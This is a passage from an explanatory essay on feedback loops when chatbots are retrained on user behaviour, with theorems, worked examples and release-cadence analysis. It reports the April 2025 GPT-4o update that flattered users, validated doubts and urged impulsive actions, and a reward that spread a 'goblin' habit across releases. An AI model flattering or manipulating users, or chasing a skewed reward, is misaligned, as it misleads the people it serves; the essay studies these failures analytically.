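The search experiment also deliberately excludes habits. Its analysis assumes that rearranging one page doesn't affect how people react to the next, so the researchers kept the changes too small for people to notice. Its percentages don't apply to chatbots, which normally give one answer instead of a ranked list. But the experiment shows that people's response can be strong, immediate and reinforcing without their tastes changing.

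Experiments on writing mostly measure the direct effect. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Among the 27 who let the model write a large part of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without access. The other 28 used the model lightly or not at all, and their essays were much like those of people without access.

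So the change seems to have come from sentences the model wrote, not from a change in how people write on their own. But people chose how much to use the model, so the comparison with heavy users isn't randomized. Those with no strong view about money may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

Abdulhai and colleagues also took 86 student essays written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had models from three companies revise them. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions changed it more, and in a similar direction for all three models. This experiment compares having a model with having none, but ε concerns the replacement of one model by another, so the results don't yield ε. If different models change writing in similar ways, replacing one with another could change the web much less than the arrival of chatbots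 did.

Ratings might not correct this kind of change. Heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was with theirs. Judgements that a company would like to treat as independent can change too. A detector classified 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 as written by AI, although the conference prohibited AI-written reviews. The scores in those reviews were on average one point higher than the scores in human reviews.

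### Calculating b from three releases

If the response is affine, a company doesn't need a special experiment, because three successive models are enough. Suppose a company predicts how many minutes people will spend on a conversation, retrains without a penalty, and gets predictions of 4, 5 and 5.6 from three successive models. The prediction first rose by 1 and then by 0.6, so the loop multiplier is 0.6. Without a penalty, this is also b. (With a penalty δ, b is the multiplier times 1 + δ.)

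The rest follows from the update rule. The model-independent signal is 5 − 0.6 × 4 = 2.6, and the stable prediction is 2.6/(1 − 0.6) = 6.5. The company could deploy that prediction at once instead of approaching it over many rounds. For a model that makes many predictions, Hardt combines them in one ratio:

multiplier = average of (first change × second change) / average of (first change)².

The method works even if the loop is diverging. If successive predictions are 4, 5 and 6.2, they rise by 1 and then by 1.2, so we can calculate a multiplier of 1.2 long before the predictions become implausibly large.

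Its weakness is that it attributes every change to the model. The table shows what happens if something else changes between the second and third models.

| Change before the third model | Third prediction | Estimated b | True b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Signal rises from 2.6 to 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Signal falls from 2.6 to 1.4 | 4.4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Response strengthens to 0.7 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

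A modest rise in the signal, perhaps because of a holiday, makes a loop that settles look like one with no stable point. A fall makes a reinforcing response look like an opposing one. The resulting error in the estimate is the change in the signal divided by the first change in the prediction, so the estimate gets worse as the loop settles. If the prediction had first risen by only 0.1, a shift of 0.4 in the signal would put the estimate off by 4. Hardt acknowledges that the ratio no longer isolates the response under drift, unless the company can assume something about how the signal and the response change over time.

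### Calculating it from simultaneous versions

Drift does much less harm if the company runs the versions at the same time. Suppose it deploys predictions of 4 and 5 to random halves of its users. If b = 0.6, the average outcomes differ by 0.6 whatever the signal is that week.

Gao and colleagues developed a version of this idea for models with several parameters, as part of a method for putting confidence intervals around retrained models. Besides the current model, the company deploys one variant for each parameter, with that parameter raised by a small amount η. It uses the differences in the resulting data to fit a function, called the score, which estimates how much more or less likely each data point becomes as each parameter rises. It then calculates

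change in the retrained model per unit of change in the deployed one = −(average curvature)⁻¹ × average of (gradient × score).

The average of gradient times score is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as the data shift. Dividing it by the curvature gives the distance that the minimum of the loss moves. The convergence proof used the same reasoning, but with the worst possible shift and the least possible curvature, whereas here both are averages over actual data. The result is the loop multiplier m for a model with one parameter, and a matrix for a larger model. The norm of that matrix is the largest factor by which retraining multiplies the size of a small change.

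Choosing η involves a compromise. If it is too small, noise hides the differences between the variants, and if it is too large, the differences no longer describe small changes. With the best choice, the guaranteed error falls only like the eighth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. The method did considerably better than that in the paper's experiments, where 10,000 repetitions gave these averages:

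| Setting | Parameters | True norm | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated lending, weak response | 1 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Simulated lending, strong response | 1 | 0.572 | 0.033 |
| Simulated support for students | 4 | 0.131 | 0.044 |
| Router for a language model | 5 | 0.066 | 0.011 |

For the students and the router, the researchers could calculate the score from the known rules for assigning support or choosing a mode. They had to learn it from the data only in the lending simulations, which had a single parameter. Learning the score is harder, and a chatbot company would have to do it because nobody has a formula for how users respond.

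A company cannot feasibly test a separate variant for each of a billion parameters. It could vary a few traits instead, such as the length of answers or how readily the chatbot agrees, but it would learn only how people respond to those traits. The estimate also applies to small changes around the current model, so it could miss a sudden change in their response just beyond the range of the variants.

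### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of ratings changing a deployed chatbot is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

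OpenAI's launch checks included no test for this behaviour. The company completed the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions given to the model, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its initial account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

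A single update is too little evidence to call this either a runaway that OpenAI stopped in time or one swing of an oscillation. In the earlier table of one-number loops, every loop moved from 0 to 1 in the first round, and only in later rounds did some settle, some oscillate and some run away. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes training a successor on the flattering model's ratings. OpenAI chose to restore the previous behaviour, whereas in an oscillation retraining would bring it back.

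OpenAI had also changed the training procedure for this update by adding a reward, so the update wasn't another round of the same retraining loop. The new reward could have made the model more flattering even if users had responded to every model in the same way. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it didn't publish measurements of flattery that could be compared across them.

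The episode supports a claim about the direction of the effect, which is that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and that giving them more weight can make a released model more agreeable. We can't tell from it how much of people's taste for agreement came from earlier chatbots, and so how much of it belongs to b. User feedback after the launch also pushed the other way, by helping to convince OpenAI that it had made a mistake. That feedback worked through the judgement of OpenAI's staff, and a company that retrained automatically on thumbs-up ratings might have missed it.

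### Changes over several releases

A later episode at OpenAI looks more like a runaway, although user ratings did not cause it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, then rose further with GPT-5.4 and again with GPT-5.5.

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per answer elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. The habit then spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI also found many examples containing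 these words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it describes the reuse of model-written answers as a feedback loop.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit grew again in that model, even though it never offered the personality.

This is the closest published case to a runaway over several releases, and it didn't require users to change. But growth in one direction doesn't prove that the loop multiplier was above 1. A constant reward for one answer can make that answer more common at every release even if the reward never responds to the model, as the earlier example with a moving reference showed. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reusing the models' answers.

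Meta's character model has the longest published series of releases retrained on user traffic. Nie and colleagues report seven-day A/B tests for eight versions deployed between July 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Apart from the setback with version 12, the published results show no sign of oscillation.

Steady rises in engagement don't rule out a slow runaway, though, because either real improvement or a growing bias towards engaging answers would produce them. Reassuringly, the rate at which characters violated their instructions, a measure independent of engagement, fell from 26.6% to 5.8%.

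Meta also kept much of the users' response out of the training data. It tested models that predicted five user reactions, including love emojis, thumbs down and written feedback, but found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two predictions, the chance of a thumbs up and the chance that the user would continue within ten minutes, and only to help select answers for fine-tuning. Meta capped each character at 3% of the sampled conversations and adjusted the mix of prompts to match either its original traffic or preset targets. When annotators compared answers, Meta discarded pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. The smooth series is therefore evidence that a heavily managed loop can avoid large swings, but only weak evidence about how strongly users respond.

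Meta probably has the data to answer this better. In each A/B test, randomly chosen users talked to a new version while others talked to the baseline in the same week. Comparing the two groups' prompts and reactions, not just their engagement, would measure the short-term response to eight successive models.

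## What the timing of releases does to the loop

Theorem 3.5 doesn't specify how much time passes between rounds of retraining. It assumes that users respond to each model fully and at once, so daily and yearly releases would produce the same sequence of models. But if people take weeks to change their habits, a daily release reaches them long before they have finished reacting to the last one. How often models are released can then determine whether the loop settles.

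### Users who remember earlier models

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map D(θ) with a rule that takes both the deployed model and the data distribution just before that model's release. Their example is loan applicants who can only adjust the finances they already have, and who hear about a bank's new criteria at different times.

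Let Tr(d; θ) be the distribution that follows d when the company deploys θ. Their sensitivity condition covers both inputs:

W(Tr(d; θ), Tr(d′; φ)) ≤ ε W(d, d′) + ε‖θ − φ‖.

If ε is below 1 and the company keeps one model in service, the data settle at a distribution that depends only on that model. The loop as a whole has settled when the data have stopped moving and the model is the best fit to them. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique pair of this kind, at a linear rate, if

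ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

When β equals γ, ε must therefore be below ½ instead of 1. An example in the paper shows that the stricter limit is necessary. It uses squared-error loss, and each outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the prediction. The best prediction is the previous outcome, so each retraining multiplies any deviation from the fixed point by 2ε. At ε = 0.6 the loop diverges, although the original theorem allows that value.

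The new condition is the old one applied to a model's long-run effect. If a model stays in service, its influence accumulates over the rounds to at most ε + ε² + ε³ + …, which is ε/(1 − ε). Requiring this total to be below γ/β gives the condition above. At ε = 0.6, the loop fails because the total is 1.5, which exceeds γ/β. The delay alone would not have caused the failure.

Another of their examples describes gradual adaptation. In each round the data move a fraction κ of the way from where they are to D(θ), so the influence never adds up to more than D(θ) allows. Their theorem can't cover this case if κ is below ½, because the share of old data, 1 − κ, counts towards ε. But the original proof extends to it easily. If two histories have led to data that are a distance W apart, the best fits to those data are at most (β/γ)W apart. After the next round, the data are at most

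(1 − κ + κεβ/γ) W

apart, where ε is now the sensitivity of D alone. The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever εβ/γ is. Gradual adaptation therefore never breaks the original guarantee, though it can weaken the guaranteed rate. With εβ/γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, the factor is 0.95 instead of 0.5.

A company could also wait until the data have almost stopped changing before it retrains. Brown and colleagues compared this policy with retraining every round in the bank simulation, using three groups of applicants. One group reacted to the current model, another to the model before it, and the third to the model before that. When applicants' influence was moderate, retraining every third round took fewer retrainings to converge. Retraining every round converged sooner in every setting they tried. Except at the strongest influence, both policies produced accurate models long before the models stopped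 changing.

### A loop with a clock

The following illustration adds time to the one-number model. Let T be the release interval and τ the users' adaptation time. Between releases, users move a fraction

κ = 1 − exp(−T/τ)

of the way to their full response. This is 63% if T equals τ and about 10% if T is a tenth of τ. The full response to a model θ is bθ, and the company sets each new model to a plus the current response. The response at the moment of release is therefore θ − a, and by the next release it has become (1 − κ)(θ − a) + κbθ. Adding a gives

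θ(next) = κa + (1 − κ(1 − b))θ.

The loop multiplier is 1 − κ(1 − b). This is the formula for gradient steps with κ in place of the step size, so an unfinished reaction by users has the same effect as an unfinished training run by the company. The stable point is a/(1 − b) however often the company releases a model.

Suppose b is −1.5, because users push back against whatever the model does. If they adapt fully between releases, the multiplier is −1.5 and the oscillation grows. If they adapt only halfway, it is −0.25 and the loop settles quickly. The loop is stable if κ is below 0.8, which means that releases are less than about 1.6τ apart.

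Now suppose b is 1.2. The multiplier is 1 + 0.2κ, which is above 1 at any cadence. For an adaptation time of one month, the table shows the size of a deviation from the stable point after a year, as a multiple of its initial size.

| Releases | b = 0.5 | b = −1.5 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 0.003 | Almost 0 | 10.5 |
| Monthly | 0.01 | 0.001 | 4.2 |
| Quarterly | 0.08 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Yearly | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

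Faster releases can cure an oscillation but not a runaway, and they make a runaway grow faster in calendar time. Slower releases aren't always safer, either. They help only in the last column. In the first they delay a correction that would have happened anyway, and in the second a change from monthly to quarterly releases turns a stable loop into an unstable one. (Yearly releases swing harder still, but there is only one swing a year.)

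Shortening the release interval prevents oscillation only if the training data are recent enough. If training and testing take a full release interval, each model reflects users' behavior from one release earlier, and the longest stable interval for b = −1.5 falls from 1.6τ to 1.1τ. If the delay instead stays fixed while releases become more and more frequent, the oscillation returns once the delay exceeds about 2.1τ. A delay of this kind let the goblin habit grow again in GPT-5.5.

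How often models are released also does not reduce the direct effect. A new model's answers enter the logs from its first hour, so only the part of the response that comes from people can lag.

### Estimating the full response without waiting

Slow adaptation can mislead a company that tries to measure b from successive releases. With b = −1.5, an adaptation time of a month and weekly releases, κ is about 0.21 and the multiplier is about 0.48. The three-release calculation would return 0.48 instead of −1.5, so the response would look mildly reinforcing and the loop would look like one that settles. If the company then switched to quarterly releases, it would get a growing oscillation.

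Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, developed a method that avoids this mistake. They wanted to find the model with the lowest loss after the population has fully adapted to it, which a company can't observe just by deploying a model once. Their method uses recent deployments to estimate two effects separately: how much the data change when the model changes, and how much they depend on their own previous state. For data described by one number,

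long-run effect = effect of the model / (1 − effect of the previous state).

In the weekly example, the model's effect is 0.21 × (−1.5), or about −0.31, and the previous state's effect is 0.79. Dividing the model's effect by 0.21 recovers −1.5.

The company can't estimate these two numbers from ordinary retraining. Each new model is a plus the current response, so the model and the previous state always change by the same amount, and the company can't separate their effects. It has to vary the model slightly on purpose, which is why Izzo and colleagues add small random changes to each update. Their method also needs at least twice as many recent deployments as the model has parameters, so it isn't feasible for a whole chatbot. They point out that people probably react to a few visible features rather than to individual parameters, and they give a version of the method that uses this when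 the company knows those features.

The proof requires the influence of the past to fade, the response to be smooth and the data to follow a known family of distributions, such as bell curves with an unknown mean. The guaranteed convergence is slow. Even with exact measurements, halving the bound on the squared slope of the long-run loss takes about 32 times as many deployments. The method converged much faster in simulations. In one, the population needed 64 deployments to lose 99% of its old state, but the method came close to the optimum within 50. In a simulation of spammers adapting to a filter, the method needed only six deployments, while repeated gradient descent ended at a stable model whose loss was about 10% higher.

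Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this setting as a decision process in which the state is the current data distribution and the action is the choice of model. General-purpose reinforcement learning could work here, but they expect specialized methods to be more efficient because the company sees samples of the data at every step, not just a score.

### When the world changes too

Users' behavior also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic therefore let the outside source in their version of the theorem change from round to round. The stable model then moves, and retraining has to follow it. If m = (1 − α)εβ/γ is below 1, where α is the smallest outside share in any round, they prove that

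total excess loss ≤ L/(1 − m) × (initial distance + total movement of the stable model).

The excess loss compares each deployed model with the model that would have been stable in that round. L is the largest possible change in a model's loss on its own data per unit of change in its parameters.

When the world is changing, the factor 1/(1 − m) means that stronger feedback leaves the deployed model further behind the stable prediction. In the one-number model with full adaptation, suppose the signal a rises by 0.1 every round. With m = 0.5, the stable prediction rises by 0.2 a round, and the deployed model eventually trails it by 0.4. With m = 0.9, the stable prediction rises by 1 a round, and the model eventually trails it by 10. The effect of the starting point fades in both cases, as the convergence theory implies, but this is of little use in the second case because the model remains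 so far from the stable prediction.

Lee and Zrnic tested the effect of outside data on a simulated lender, using credit records from 30,000 people. A larger share of outside data reduced the excess loss when the source was the same in every round, but increased it when the source changed at random each round. This qualifies the advice to add data that no model has influenced. Such data steady the loop if they stay the same, as the rules of arithmetic do. But the correct answers to questions about the news can change between rounds of retraining, even when no model has influenced them.

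Hardt shows that if the signal and the response follow a regular cycle and each round still shrinks differences between models, retraining settles into a cycle of the same length. A chatbot that changes with every school year could therefore be in a healthy loop, even if its history looks like an oscillation.

Longer release intervals make all of this harder because more things change between one model and the next. With quarterly releases, the model in use just before each release was trained on data at least three months old.

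### Deploying after every update or waiting for more data

A company can also delay a release to collect more data, even if users react instantly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two ways of running gradient descent. Under greedy deployment, the company releases the model after every update on a single data point. Under lazy deployment, it makes many updates on data from the deployed model before releasing the result. The number of these updates before release k + 1 grows roughly like kʳ, where the company chooses r.

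Greedy and lazy deployment both converge if ε is below γ/β. Ignoring constant factors, to bring the average squared distance from the stable model down to 0.0001, greedy deployment needs on the order of 10,000 data points and 10,000 releases, while lazy deployment with r = 2 needs only about 100 releases but roughly a million data points. A larger r reduces the number of releases further and brings the amount of data closer to what greedy deployment needs.

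Whether greedy or lazy deployment works better depends on how strongly the data respond to the deployed model. Greedy deployment behaves like ordinary training on a loss whose curvature is γ − εβ instead of γ. This makes little difference when ε is small, but as ε approaches γ/β, almost no curvature remains and each noisy update makes little progress. Lazy deployment trains on a fixed data distribution between releases, so ε doesn't weaken those updates. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when the model's influence was weak, and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. On the simulated bank, greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100.

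Lazy deployment and the cadence model favor different release intervals because they address different problems. In the cadence model, short intervals solve the problem of a strong opposing response. Lazy deployment reduces noise, and it assumes that users have fully adapted by the time the first new data point arrives. A company with a popular chatbot collects so much data that noise may hardly matter for common requests, even with daily releases. For rare requests, such as questions in a language with few speakers, a short interval might leave the company with almost nothing to train on.

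Less intuitively, outside change may also favor waiting. Lee and Zrnic analyzed both schedules when the stable model moves over time. With enough data between releases, the guarantee for lazy deployment depends only on how far the stable model moves in total. For greedy deployment, their bound on the average excess loss shrinks to zero only if the movement per round falls faster than 1/t. They don't know whether greedy deployment is really worse or whether a better proof would close the gap. It might be worse because its steps shrink over time, so the model barely adjusts to late changes in the world.

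### Keeping old logs

Old logs slow the loop in much the same way as slow users. Suppose that a company gives its existing pool of data a weight w in each retraining and the newest data a weight 1 − w. Under squared error, the current model is already the average of the old pool, so the multiplier becomes

1 − (1 − w)(1 − b).

This is the cadence formula with 1 − w in place of κ. With b = −1.5 and instant adaptation, giving half the weight to old data changes the multiplier from −1.5 to −0.25. With b = 1.2, the same weighting only reduces the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.1.

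If the company instead averages the last n rounds equally and discards everything older, the one-number loop settles whenever b is between −n and 1. Each extra round in the average therefore allows the loop to settle under a stronger opposing response, but the limit on a reinforcing response stays at 1. Release timing matters here too, because companies may well keep logs for a fixed period. Ninety days of logs cover three monthly releases but only one quarterly release. With b = −1.5 and instant adaptation, the loop would settle under monthly releases but not under quarterly ones.

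Khorsandi and colleagues study the general case, where the response can have many dimensions. They proved convergence for averages over any number of recent rounds, but averaging just two still gives their best guarantee. They also proved that, under the original theorem's conditions, there is a loop in which no weighting of past rounds can reduce the error faster than by a factor of εβ/(2γ) per round. If εβ/γ is 0.9, ordinary retraining may need 22 rounds for each tenfold reduction in the error. Under the new bound, no weighting of past rounds can guarantee that reduction in two rounds, but three might be enough.

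The credit-scoring experiment compared training on data from the latest round, the last two rounds, the last four, the more recent half of all rounds, and every round. Longer histories reduced the change in loss that each deployment caused, but the added benefit shrank quickly. Using the more recent half gave results similar to using every round. Training time and memory grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

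Training on old logs also makes a model slower to track changes in the world. In the earlier example with m = 0.5 and a signal that rises by 0.1 a round, giving half the weight to old data doubles the lag from 0.4 to 0.8. A company can reduce oscillation in its loop by releasing more often or by keeping more old data, but only more frequent releases also keep the model up to date.

### Who adapts to whom

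Users in the cadence model react only to the current model, but some people look further ahead. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that when they do, timing can change where the loop settles as well as whether it settles.

Suppose spammers revise their emails once a week. If the company keeps the same filter for months, the spammers' best plan is to write whatever gets past that filter, so the company leads and the spammers follow. If the company retrains every couple of hours, an email that beats today's filter may be blocked tomorrow. The spammers then do better by choosing emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted to them, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, when both sides learn gradually and one is much faster, the loop converges to the equilibrium in which the slower side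 leads.

If the company uses logistic regression and people can change their features but not their true labels, both sides are better off when the people lead. So fast retraining can benefit users as well as the company.

Frequent retraining can also let organized users manipulate the model. The paper cites a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to respond to the apparent shortage, and came back when fares had risen. A single chatbot user has too little effect on the next model for this to work. A marketing firm that wanted a chatbot to recommend its clients might have enough, especially if the company retrained on ratings every few hours with little human review.

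### How often companies retrain

Few companies publish the interval between releases. Cursor's is the shortest, at about five hours for its Composer model. Meta deployed a new version of its character model every five or six weeks on average, and OpenAI made major updates to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks. The OpenAI figure counts updates whether or not they used new ratings.

If users' adaptation time τ were a month, they would complete 0.7% of their response between Cursor's releases, about 72% between Meta's and about 91% between OpenAI's. With b = −1.5, the first two loops would settle and the third would oscillate. Nobody has published a measurement of τ for any of these products, and it surely differs between habits. In the experiment with image generators, people changed how they wrote prompts in less than half an hour. Five hours is long enough for a full response when a habit forms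 that quickly. A programmer's growing reluctance to check the code that an assistant writes might take months.

Companies could help by disclosing their schedules in a standard form. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) propose a public document for reinforcement learning systems that lists the feedback a system uses, what it optimizes and when its developers should revisit those choices. Such a document could also include the retraining interval and the delay between collecting data and releasing the model trained on them.

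### Fast correction or time to test

The argument for short intervals between releases is that mistakes don't last as long. A company that retrains often can follow changes in what people ask, and it encounters an opposing response before it has fully developed. Each release also tends to differ less from the one before, so a single bad update should do less harm.

But short intervals leave little time for tests. Cursor could release 33 more models before it finished a seven-day A/B test like Meta's on the first one. Longer intervals also give people time to raise doubts, but this helps only if the company acts on them. OpenAI didn't do so before it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o.

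Even a week-long test may be too short to detect a habit. If users take a month to adapt, it captures only about a fifth of their eventual response. A company could test every release this way and still miss a deviation that keeps growing slowly, because the change from one model to the next would always look small. With b = 1.2, a deviation takes about a year to grow tenfold under daily releases, 19 months under monthly ones and more than three years under quarterly ones. The slower schedules give the company more time to notice the growth, but only if it compares each model with much older ones, not just its predecessor.

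Rolling back a model has a similar limitation, because users' habits don't revert immediately. If their adaptation time is a month, 37% of any change in their habits would remain a month after the rollback, and ratings collected in the meantime would still reflect the withdrawn model. The flattering version of GPT-4o was fully deployed for only about four days. At that rate, users would have made about an eighth of their full adjustment to it. If OpenAI had taken three months to notice the problem, users would have made 95% of that adjustment.
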